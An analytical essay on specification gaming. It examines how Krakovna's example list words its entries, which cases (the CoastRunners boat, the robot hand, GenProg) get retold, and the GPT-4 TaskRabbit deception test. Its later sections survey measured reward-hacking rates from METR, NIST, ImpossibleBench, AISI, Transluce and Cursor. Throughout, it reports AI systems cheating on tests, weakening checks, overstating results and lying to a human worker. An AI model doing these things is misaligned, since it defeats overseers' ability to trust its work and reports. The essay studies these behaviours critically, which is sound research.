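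The argument that fear of AI catastrophe is merely the product of an ideology is easier to challenge. Kahane complains that scholars in parts of the humanities and social sciences propose a surprising hypothesis about where a view came from, then treat the hypothesis as established and the view as discredited. Anyone who dismisses the gaming examples because of the movements that Gebru and Torres describe has to avoid each of these steps. Such critics may also have their own interests. People who want more attention paid to the harm AI does today have a reason to welcome the idea that talk of catastrophe is ideological, and so do people who want to sell AI without regulation. If having an interest in the conclusion were enough to discredit someone's evidence, it would discredit the critics' evidence too.

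A better test of whether motives distorted the master list would be adversarial collaboration, which Summerfield and colleagues recommend and in which people who disagree design a study together. Safety researchers and sceptics could each take the same pool of incidents, including the successes and the mediocre solutions, and mark which ones meet Krakovna's definition without seeing each other's answers. They could start with the published anecdotes from digital evolution. If the two groups marked nearly the same cases, there would be little reason to suspect that motives had distorted the selection. If they disagreed, the disputed cases would show where the collectors' outlook had made a difference.

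## How the wording of an entry changes what it seems to show

If sceptics and safety researchers sorted the same pool of incidents, they would work from written descriptions, and the wording might determine some of their answers. Most readers know these cases only from a one- or two-sentence entry on the master list. Whoever shortens a page of explanation to that length has to choose which details to drop and which verbs to use.

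### Four entries and the fuller accounts

The April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* lists Charles Ofria's digital organisms under the title "Playing dumb". The entry begins with a researcher who "wanted to limit the replication rate" of an organism, which sounds like an attempt to contain it. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, Ofria only wanted to hold the rate constant so that it wouldn't muddle a study of mutations.

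The entry also changes what the organisms detected. In the fuller account they detected inputs that never varied, but in the entry they evolved to "recognize when they were in the test environment" and to play dead "so they would not be eliminated". Reacting to a fixed input is much simpler than recognising a test, and "so they would" makes an effect of selection sound like the organisms' reason. Biologists use the same shorthand when they write that a moth is grey so that birds won't see it. Readers know that moths don't plot, but some readers of the master list already wonder whether AI systems do.

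Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described the deleted answer files on a single slide of his talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The test compared the program's output with a file of trusted output. GenProg's fix was to delete that file and output nothing, and Weimer commented, "Garbage In, Garbage Out". The entry omits this comment but reproduces the test and the fix almost word for word, so readers can see that the test was badly written.

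The list adds that GenProg "learns to delete" the files. In Lehman and colleagues' version, one candidate deleted them, and its peers then scored perfectly too. That candidate therefore had no advantage over the others, so selection had little to reinforce, and "learns" is probably the wrong word. For the sorting program that always returned an empty list, Weimer noted in brackets that more tests yield a better repair. The list's entry quotes the lines above that note but omits it.

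The mushroom entry differs most from its source. In the entry, neural networks had to classify edible and poisonous mushrooms but "didn't actually learn any features of the input images". The networks in the cited paper, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), never received an image. A simulated organism meets eight food items, four in summer and four in winter, and half of the items in each season are poisonous. Eight input neurons signal which item is present, and two more signal reward or punishment after the organism eats. The experimenters deliberately left out vision and assumed that an earlier stage of the brain had identified the food.

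The mushrooms seem to come from Lehman and colleagues, who illustrated the task with an edible apple and a poisonous mushroom, and compared the networks to a blind person who could pick out poisonous mushrooms by colour. The networks had evolved almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Since food and poison always alternated, a network could do perfectly by reversing its most recent reward. But the list links to the 2015 paper, where this trick no longer works because the food comes in random order. A network that alternated between eating and ignoring would be right only half the time.

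The original account of the robot hand already used a loaded word, "trick". OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. The program builds a model of the reward from those choices and uses it to train the agent. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects put its hand between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". OpenAI gave this as an example of agents adopting policies that "trick the evaluators".

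On the master list, the hand "pretends to grasp" the object, and in the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". An optical illusion can fool someone, but pretending requires some idea of an audience, and the robot could have learned the behaviour without one. From the camera's angle, a hand in front of an object looks like a hand holding it, so the evaluator would have favoured such clips and training would have made the behaviour more frequent.

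### The wrong reward for the Lego block

The 2020 post about the Lego block mistakenly made a fixed bonus sound like a reward that increased with height, which puzzled a reader. If the reward had increased with height, the agent should have flipped the block and then placed it on the blue one, raising its bottom face further. Under the real reward, stacking the block upside down would have been harder than just flipping it and would have earned no extra reward.

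Krakovna promised to correct the description in a later version, but the sentence was still the same in July 2026. The error may also have spread to the list. The April 2024 copy of the list correctly mentions a threshold, but an unofficial copy of a later version, posted online as *Goal Misgeneralisation*, gives the objective as "Maximize the height of the bottom face". Whoever made that copy shortened some entries, so the mistake may not be Krakovna's.

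The designers' mistake was choosing a threshold that a flipped block could reach. A reader who relies on the faulty version will think they rewarded height and will look for the wrong fix.

### Who supplied the loaded words

The neutral sources are mostly more colourful than the list, which counts against any suspicion that safety researchers rewrote dull bug reports in the language of deceit. Lehman and colleagues call the somersault of Krcah's jumping creatures a "cheat" and GenProg's file-deleting program a "rogue candidate". They also wrote that Ofria's organisms were "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator. Weimer calls automated program repair "a whiny child" that gets into the bath but won't wash because nobody told it to.

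The corresponding entries on the master list use milder wording. Krcah's creatures "flipped over instead of jumping", the food-sorting networks "took advantage of" the order, and neither the predator nor the rogue appears. Safety researchers supplied the main loaded word in only one of the four cases compared above, the robot hand, and they had run that experiment themselves.

Shortening an account can mislead readers more than the choice of words does. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", and they explain the mechanism behind most of the exploits. Someone who has read that will take "cheat" as a figure of speech. A two-sentence entry has no room for the warning, so readers can more easily take even a milder word literally.

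For example, in one entry, an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of a game with monsters that shoot fireballs. The imitation was imperfect, and the agent found ways of moving that made the fireballs disappear. The list quotes the experimenters' own description of the agent moving "as if it has superpowers". A reader commenting on a forum copy of Krakovna's post dropped the "as if" and said that this was "literally" hacking the Matrix to gain superpowers.

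A better example for the critic comes from *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which also includes language-model cases from 2022 and 2023. In one, titled "Bing - manipulation", Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future and that the second *Avatar* film hadn't come out. A chatbot that was just stubborn and wrong about the date would produce the same conversation. The cited source is a Reddit post whose title is a joke about customer service, so the word "manipulation" probably came from whoever wrote the entry. The word is also more likely to mislead readers here than "mischief" is for a program-repair tool, because people can seriously believe that a chatbot manipulates its users.

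### The objection to "gaming" and "hack"

A commenter on Krakovna's blog objected that the basic terms "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its designer intended and defies it.

Taken literally, the suggestion is false for most of the older cases. Sims's creatures could respond only to their simulated world, and the algorithm that bred them had only their scores, so neither had any access to what Sims wanted. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may well be able to tell what its designer wanted, so the same words could be literally true of it. This difference is a reason to be careful about using one term for both kinds of system.

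The definition of specification gaming is more careful than the name. Krakovna wrote in 2018 that the behaviour occurs "when the objective is poorly specified", and the 2020 post attributes it to misspecification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". Lehman and colleagues instead chose a careful heading for many of the same cases, "misspecified fitness functions", which places the fault with the experimenter, but then wrote about cheating and mischief.

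"Misspecification" would be a more neutral name than "gaming", but it also covers cases where a badly chosen objective produces a system that scores poorly and does nothing of interest. "Gaming" conveys that the system scored high without fulfilling the objective's purpose, and it's hard to think of another short word that does.

There is a little evidence about how outsiders read the list. In November 2018, Schaefer (2018), in *AI and safety*, told a mailing list for system-safety engineers about Krakovna's database of AIs that make undesirable choices. "Choices" is the kind of word the objection is about. But after reading the entries, another engineer, Dariusz Walter, concluded that none of the systems seemed to have broken any of its rules. Walter called the solutions "ingenious" and attributed the problem to gaps in the rules and in the simulated environments. Squair (2018), in *AI and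 safety*, replied with the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes in ways the wisher regrets. Squair also cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that people should judge safety against what they want, because the specification can always be wrong.

These engineers think about faulty specifications for a living, so they may be harder to mislead than most readers. Blaming the specification did not reassure Walter either. He went on to imagine a machine that has to keep a thermal sensor's reading of a human within limits, and that might do so by beheading the person and putting the head in a slow cooker on the right setting.

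### A good sign or a problem

Krakovna and colleagues separate the behaviour from blame by describing two perspectives on it. Researchers who develop reinforcement learning algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. If an agent finds a loophole in an Atari game and scores highly, the algorithm has worked, and the gaming is "a good sign". For people who want the agent to do something useful, such as stack Lego blocks, the same ingenuity causes a problem.

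They attribute the difference between the flipped block and AlphaGo's Move 37 to whether the specification was right. Since they have no objective way to tell such cases apart, they have to rely on the designer's intention, which someone has to state.

The master list most often uses the word "instead" to mark the difference between what a system did and what its designers wanted. In one entry, the agent flips the block "instead of lifting it", and in another, Krcah's creatures flip over "instead of jumping". "Instead" sounds much less dramatic than "cheat", but without those phrases both entries would describe a system that did well by its measure rather than one that failed.

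Usually nobody would dispute the intended goal stated in an entry. Sims, for example, did want to see walking. The goal is less clear for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, where an evolutionary algorithm found that it could bait an opponent into following it off a cliff, earn enough points for an extra life, and repeat this forever. *Goal Misgeneralisation* gives the intended goal as playing "in a human-like manner". Lehman and colleagues, who describe a different exploit from the same experiments, say the objective of such research is to maximise the game score. By that standard, luring the opponent off the cliff was a success. The collector seems to have supplied an intention that the experimenters may not have had.

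The later version of the list at least makes this easy to notice, because it gives the intended goal and the misspecified goal for most entries. In the April 2024 copy, readers have to work out both from the description.

### What happened after the exploit

Neither version has a column for how the experimenters fixed the problem. But for at least nine of the 14 entries that name Lehman and colleagues' paper as finder or source, the paper reports a fix that eventually worked.

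A few entries mention a fix. An entry about simulated hide-and-seek quotes the developers' explanation that hiders ran off endlessly with a box only "in rare cases", and only when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The entry on Ofria's organisms describes only the fix that failed.

The table shows what experimenters did in eight cases. In the case of the vibrating soft robots, the simulator used coarser time steps for smaller bodies, so the robots evolved to have only a few cells. They sank into the floor between time steps and drifted along on the force that pushed them back out.

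| Case | What the experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating food and poison | Randomised the order | Solved |
| Robot hand | Added thick white lines that showed depth | Solved |
| Robots that walked up walls | Closed the bug in the game engine | The robots walked around the walls |
| Vibrating soft robots | Added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time step | More realistic movement |
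| GenProg's false repairs | Changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours | Working repairs, eventually |
| Ofria's organisms | Randomised the test inputs, then tracked each line of descent | The second change worked |
| Krcah's jumping creatures | Measured the lowest block instead of the centre of gravity | Somersaults |
| Superimposed carbon atoms | Patched the energy model | The algorithm found another flaw |

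These omissions matter more than the choice of verbs. A reader who dislikes "pretends" can replace it with "appears", because the entry still describes what the hand did, but no reader can work out a missing fix from the entry. The claim that such failures are hard to prevent is about how much effort prevention takes, and the list leaves that out. Lehman and colleagues write that the experimenters "easily solved" the problem with the food-sorting networks by shuffling the food, but someone who reads about the networks only in the list could well think the problem was a deep one.

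Weimer gives an even simpler example, which isn't on the master list. A small web server had a bug that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The experimenters gave GenProg five tests, none of which apparently checked that POST still worked, and GenProg removed POST. When they added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

Weimer drew a general rule from such cases:

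repair quality = min(technique, test suite).

A repair can be no better than the weaker of the algorithm and the tests, so a stronger algorithm doesn't help once the tests are the limit. Weimer also suggested asking of any test whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Asking about empty programs might well have exposed the flaw in the sorting test in advance. Asking about crashes covers another of GenProg's "repairs", which made the programming language PHP crash every time and was recorded as a pass because of a mix-up over error codes. So designers can sometimes close a whole class of loopholes with one check. These questions would probably have missed the deleted answer file, though, since an empty program doesn't delete anything.

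A safety researcher could fairly reply that fixing an exploit afterwards isn't the same as preventing it. Every repair in the table depended on somebody first noticing the exploit, in a laboratory where the failure did little harm. But this reply implies that the difficulty is noticing exploits rather than repairing them, and the list has no column for how anyone noticed them either.

Leaving out the fixes also hides some of the best evidence for the safety researchers' view. Krcah's creatures began to somersault after he changed the measure to stop them from growing into static towers, but the entry doesn't mention the towers. The entry on the carbon atoms omits the failed fix. If Krakovna wanted to show that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale, a column of attempted fixes would have helped more than ten more examples.

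GenProg would fill several rows of such a column. Between them, Weimer and Lehman and colleagues describe at least five ways it passed tests without properly repairing anything: it removed POST, returned an empty list, deleted the answers, crashed in a way that the testing software recorded as a pass, and slept forever to avoid a limit on processor time. Only the empty list and the deleted answers have entries on the master list. GenProg also produced programs that killed the process that launched them, and others that emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers they were using, suspected them of sending spam. These incidents show that the same tool repeatedly surprised one group of experts, but they don't show how many loopholes a single task has, because they involved different faulty programs.

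GenProg was still useful. In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, its creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues value it above all as an "existence proof" that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. Someone who read only the two GenProg entries on the master list would not learn that it ever repaired anything.

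## Which examples get retold

Few people will read all 62 entries on the master list, however carefully each is worded. A speech or an introduction has room for two or three examples, so the speaker or writer chooses from those that the experimenters and collectors have already selected. Most entries come from neutral sources, but that is little help if the audience hears only about the others.

### The cases safety writers choose

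Krakovna didn't describe any individual case in the text of the 2018 announcement. The examples that later writers repeat come from the 2020 post, where Krakovna and colleagues describe four: the flipped Lego block, the boat race, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, and a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Safety researchers reported the boat race and the robot hand. A robotics team at DeepMind ran the Lego experiment, and the walker comes from a video by the YouTuber Code Bullet.

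*How AI can turn your wishes against you* (Rational Animations, 2023), an animated introduction to the subject, uses two of the four examples, the Lego block and the hand. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 survey, Rogero uses the boat, the hand and the walker as the early examples before turning to current models. Jack Clark, one of the two people who first reported the boat race, used only that example in a conference speech, which he later published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025).

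| Retelling | Early cases described | From safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues | 4 | 2 |
| Rational Animations | 2 | 1 |
| Clark | 1 | 1 |
| Rogero | 3 | 2 |
| Whole master list | 62 | 8 |

Clark was retelling a case of his own, so this count excludes him. The other three mention early cases nine times in total. Five of those mentions (56%) are of safety researchers' work, which makes up 13% of the entries on the list.

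The CoastRunners boat is the favorite example. The AI company Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, used it to explain specification gaming when introducing its research on reward tampering. Koch, Langosco and colleagues hoped their experiments would draw attention to a different alignment problem, as "the CoastRunners example" had done for badly specified rewards, and they evidently expected readers to know the example.

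People with other purposes choose different examples. The general-interest blog post *Specification Gaming* describes racers that grow very long legs and fall over the finish line, and a robot vacuum cleaner. When someone collecting evidence on AI risk asked online for the strongest cases from real-world systems, one respondent suggested three entries from the master list: the Roomba and two conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The respondent admitted not seeing how the Bing conversations related to specification gaming. The request ruled out simulated boats and hands, so they resorted to one of the list's weakest entries.

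### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Clark and Dario Amodei, is the original account of the CoastRunners example. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning agents played racing games. Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

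The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

A simple model shows why circling wins. Suppose the route has *n* targets of equal value and a normal run hits each of them once. A boat that finishes collects at most *n* targets, however well it is driven. A boat circling in the lagoon collects three per lap, so it draws level after *n*/3 laps and gains with every lap after that.

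Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but thought it pointed to a general difficulty. Designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. "Often this works well", they wrote, but sometimes it leads to undesired or even dangerous actions. They suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people evaluate its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They noted that the last approach could fail if an agent learned from many games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, because it might assume the same where the stakes were higher.

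Both authors were looking for lessons of this kind. Six months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had named reward hacking as one of five practical research problems, so Amodei already had a category for the boat's behavior. Clark recalls Amodei saying at the time, "I love this boat", and "It explains the safety problem".

Their interest explains why they published the case, but there is no sign that they staged it. They say they chose the game to measure racing ability and expected the score to reflect it, and anyone can watch the video to see what the boat did. A reader who still distrusts them can instead use Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist from 1998, which also went in circles because circling earned rewards. That example supports the same lesson about rewards, and Randløv and Alstrøm were not writing about AI safety.

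### Why these cases spread

Safety writers might retell the boat and hand examples because they come from people the writers know and agree with. But the examples have other advantages that could also explain the retelling, and the master list can be used to test some of them.

One feature of the retold examples is that they give readers something to watch. All four cases in the 2020 post have a moving picture, and commenters praised the visuals when Krakovna and colleagues reposted it on the forum LessWrong. Only 28 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* link to a video or image, and six of those 28 come from safety research.

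The learning method also affects which examples get retold. Krakovna and colleagues wrote the post mainly for reinforcement learning researchers, and developers still use reinforcement learning to train language models. Of the 22 entries from before 2014, 15 involve evolutionary algorithms and only three involve reinforcement learning: the cyclist, the soccer robot and Vamplew's line-following robot. None of the three has a video, so anyone who wanted a video of a reinforcement learning agent gaming its reward had to use a more recent case, from the period when safety researchers were contributing to the list.

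These two preferences account for much of the difference. Someone who picked four entries at random from the whole list would have about an 8% chance of getting at least two from safety research. Only 21 entries date from 2016 or later and have a video or image, and six of those come from safety research. Picking four at random from those 21 raises the chance to about 32%, so two out of four is not surprising.

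Krakovna and colleagues chose each case to illustrate a different cause of gaming: the boat for rewards meant to guide an agent along the way, the Lego block for a badly specified final outcome, the hand for human feedback, and the walker for simulator bugs. They had little choice but to use the hand, because it is the only case on the list in which an agent's behaviour directly misled a human evaluator, and safety researchers were developing training from human feedback.

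Krakovna and colleagues had more choice when they picked the boat. Their list also includes a simulated pancake-making robot, from the games company Unity, that threw its pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground for longer. That example has a video, is at least as funny as the boat, and doesn't seem to have been made by anyone trying to make a point about AI safety. They may have preferred the boat because it was already well known or because it came from people who shared their concerns, but it isn't clear from their post which was the case.

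The boat is also easy to explain. Everyone knows what a race is for, so a listener sees the mistake at once, whereas explaining Ofria's organisms takes a paragraph about mutation and test environments. The same qualities appeal to people outside AI safety. *Case Study* (2025), from the textbook publisher Broadview Press, asks students what the boat implies for autonomous vehicles and robotics, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes OpenAI's post among its incidents. Robert Miles, who narrates the Rational Animations video, says he chose nine cases for an earlier video because they were particularly interesting. Motive may still play a part, but a case can become popular without it.

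Copying matters most for interpreting the counts, because it means the nine mentions in the three retellings aren't independent. Rogero cites only the 2020 post for all three early examples, and the 2023 video also draws on that post. If the mentions were independent random picks from the list, the chance that five or more would come from safety research would be about 0.3%, but without independence that figure isn't strong evidence of favouritism. Anyone who drops one case at random from a set of four, two of which come from safety research, has an even chance of keeping both of those two, so Rogero's choice is almost no evidence of Rogero's preferences. The only selection that really needs explaining is the one Krakovna and colleagues made in 2020.

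The retellings compared here are also well-known ones, not a random sample. A proper count would sample safety papers and talks at random, record every early case they mention, and trace where each author found it. The counts here support only the conclusion that several prominent introductions to specification gaming rely on safety researchers' cases much more than the master list does.

Pointing to neutral sources is a sound defence of the falling creatures and GenProg's deleted answer files, but it doesn't cover the boat or the hand, which may be the only cases the audience has heard of. A speaker who uses this defence should tell one of the older stories, even if there is no video to show.

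### How the boat changed in retelling

The boat's central behaviour survives in every version, but other details vary.

| Account | What the boat collects | How it differs from the 2016 post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three targets in a lagoon | Original account |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Green blocks along the track | The score becomes a "shaping reward" |
| Anthropic | Rewards from checkpoints | Targets become checkpoints |
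| Clark | A high-score barrel in the centre of the course | The boat sets itself on fire in order to reach the barrel again |
| Rogero | Powerups | Targets become powerups |

Substituting powerups is harmless, but substituting checkpoints could mislead readers. Checkpoints in a racing game usually mark progress around the course, so a reader of Anthropic's version might think that OpenAI had rewarded progress and the agent had found a way round it. In fact, the score didn't directly reward progress, which makes the failure less surprising.

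The term "shaping reward" causes a similar problem, because it implies that the targets were a bonus on top of a reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, the targets earned the score. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy for bad shaping would stop the boat from gaining reward by going in circles, but it wouldn't reward finishing.

Retellings also turn the fire from something that happens to the boat into something the boat does to itself. In the original account, the boat scored well despite repeatedly catching fire. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the boat as "repeatedly setting itself on fire", and in Clark's speech it is "willing" to do so for the sake of the score. Clark helped write the original account, so even a first-hand source can change the story over nine years.

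Clark then says there is no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward for being helpful. Both can exploit a flawed reward, but the speech omits the 2016 post's caution that imperfect measures often work well. Rogero adds a different caution, that simple algorithms found these early exploits "more or less by accident".

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Lost caveats distorted the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker more. Summerfield and colleagues use it as an example of selective reporting. The story is about deception rather than specification gaming, but it shows how quickly accounts of what a system did can leave out the people who helped it. In the week of GPT-4's release, Vice reported that the model had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human" to achieve its goal, but also warned that some details were unclear.

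The evaluators later released a partly redacted transcript. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they prompted the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands and typed back what appeared on the screen.

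The worker opened the 2Captcha account, but logging in required solving another puzzle. The model generated a plan to delegate this to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The model then sent the worker a request for help, and the worker solved one.

When the website presented a second puzzle, the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should "make up an excuse". It claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By the time the model returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

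These details show that GPT-4 didn't independently think of hiring someone, find a suitable website and carry out the plan. It also never managed to log in. The claim that it lied without being told to is still mostly supported, because the transcript shows no researcher telling it to lie. The hint was about who could solve the puzzle, and the model produced the excuse itself. The evaluators deliberately allowed such help to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a reasonable way to look for early signs of danger, provided that people who repeat the result also mention the help.

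The evaluators' first presentation of the TaskRabbit example is partly to blame. They published METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* on 17 March 2023, when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. In the visible text of the evaluators' report, as quoted in the essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the model "navigates to the TaskRabbit website". Only a note that appeared when a reader hovered over the text explained that a researcher had simulated the browser, so a journalist could copy the visible sentence accurately and still mislead people.

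Summerfield and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They write that the prompts and transcript aren't public, so nobody can tell whether a researcher encouraged the lie. The redacted transcript resolves much of that doubt, since it marks the sentence the researcher wrote and includes the model's reasoning just before the lie. Some doubt remains because the evaluators withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt.

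## Measured rates of reward hacking and who measured them

Since 2025, several groups have directly measured how often AI systems game their objectives, mostly by giving language models programming tasks and checking how the models got their scores. The groups call this behavior "reward hacking" or "cheating". Individual cases can't show how often it happens, even when people retell them accurately.

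These studies use much the same method. Researchers fix a set of tasks, run each model on all of them, decide which runs involved gaming, and report those runs as a share of the total. Every run counts equally, however notable it is. In the *N* × *r* × *s* model, the researchers know *N* because they carried out the runs, and *s* is close to 1 because they check every run. They can therefore calculate the rate, *r*, from their count, which can't be done from a list of examples.

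In late 2025, a centre within NIST searched logs that it had collected for other purposes, so nobody had chosen the tasks to catch models cheating. Some of the logs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, on which five models had each attempted 498 tasks. The centre found seven successful cheats in these 2,490 runs, or about 0.3%. Five were by OpenAI's o4-mini and two by its o3, and there were none by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A list of specification gaming examples would have included the seven cheats and left out the other 2,483 runs.

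Checking every run can still miss hacks. METR searched the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two hacks, the score check found one more, and the transcript review found another two.

The overlap between the two methods can help estimate how many hacks both missed, just as ecologists use overlaps to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. The model caught two of the three hacks that the high scores revealed, so it seems to catch about two-thirds. It found four hacks in total, which suggests that there were about six, one more than METR knew of. This estimate is based on very few hacks, and it is too low if both methods tend to miss the same ones. METR thinks its counts may be serious underestimates.

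Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used fixed rules to flag runs that contained hacks, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. But with a sample of only 50, as many as 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain one. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the standard environment, so the true rate of hacking there could be as high as 11%.

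METR also had a comparison group, which the ape-language researchers mostly lacked. People had attempted the same tasks with a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one case in which a person hacked a task the way the models did.

### How the choice of tasks affects the rate

Researchers who count every run can't pick out only the striking ones, but they still choose the tasks. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A correct solution would fail, so any model that passed must have cheated, which leaves little to dispute in individual cases. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks, although NIST had found no successful cheating by GPT-5 in 498 tasks from the same family of benchmarks.

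Both figures can be right. Most of NIST's tasks had an honest solution, and a model that finds one doesn't need to cheat. Zhong and colleagues measured what GPT-5 does when only cheating will pass the tests, and they allowed it up to ten attempts with feedback on each failure. The 76% figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary programming jobs. The rate also varied among impossible tasks, falling to 2.9% on a set of shorter programming problems.

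The wording of the instructions affected cheating rates as much as the tasks did. On another set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and point out any faulty test. For o3, the same change lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%. Zhong and colleagues used the strictest prompt for their main results, so they can't have been trying to get the highest possible rates.

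METR had less success with instructions. It ran o3 on one task 20 times under each of several prompts, and o3 planned to hack in 80% of the runs under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking o3 to use only the methods the designer intended raised it to 95%. That increase is three runs and could easily be chance.

In METR's tests, o3's rate of reward hacking also varied widely with the tasks. It hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems, it hacked in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those problems it hacked in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench may have prompted more hacking because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

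An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for different kinds of task:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the rate on one kind of task and each *w* is that kind's share of the total. If 10% of o3's work resembled RE-Bench and the rest resembled HCAST, it would hack in about 3.6% of its runs. If half of its work resembled RE-Bench, the figure would be about 15%. Whoever designs a benchmark sets these shares, and nobody knows what they are for the work people actually give to models.

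Some designers deliberately choose tasks that models can game. Every task in *BAITBENCH* (2026) contains a planted shortcut, and seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. The paper calls this rate a lower bound on how often agents inflate their scores when they have the opportunity. That seems reasonable only if the opportunities are as easy to find as the planted ones.

For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where the task can be gamed, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model has to log enough sales to reach a quota but has too few valid ones. Every model gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers kept the exploits easy so that weaker models could manage them too. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also makes the rates a poor guide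 to tasks without an easy exploit.

Studying real work avoids the problem of designers choosing the tasks. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own purposes. Transluce looked for agents that weakened a check on their work without permission and agents that overstated what they had achieved. In a public dataset that supplied many of the sessions, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of weakening a check and 1.8% contained a severe case of overstatement.

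These figures have selection effects. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit review rules that the agents could break. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%. Many other sessions had no review process to weaken, so they could not have counted. Overstating success also isn't quite specification gaming, because an agent can do it without a formal objective. Still, 1.9% is much closer to METR's broad figure for o3 than to the rates on tasks that researchers built to be gamed.

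### Whether the measurers' interests show in the results

Several of these groups have a stake in whether AI is dangerous. METR evaluates models for catastrophic risks. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, and Lindner works at Google DeepMind. Zhong and Raghunathan are at Carnegie Mellon University, while Carlini works at Anthropic, which publicly warns about AI risk but also sells Claude. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless report that Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on half of one set of impossible tasks.

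The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers compared work on AI scheming to ape-language research, also measures cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) covers AISI's tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to break into a simulated system while staying within the rules. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, which avoids one of the faults its researchers found in work on scheming. But it also singles out one "particularly stark" case, from a task that was accidentally impossible, so even a study that counts every run still highlights a striking story.

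Companies that sell coding tools have different interests. Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI and its own model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes how Cursor had another AI system audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of real software problems. In 63% of its successes, Opus had retrieved a published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor cut off access to such fixes, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer's fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

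Cursor had nothing to gain from reporting that its own model depended most on known answers, which makes the result more credible. But Jain also recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark, and Cursor benefits if people stop trusting rival public benchmarks. Neither interest concerns human extinction, yet the title of Cursor's post is as alarming as anything METR has published on reward hacking.

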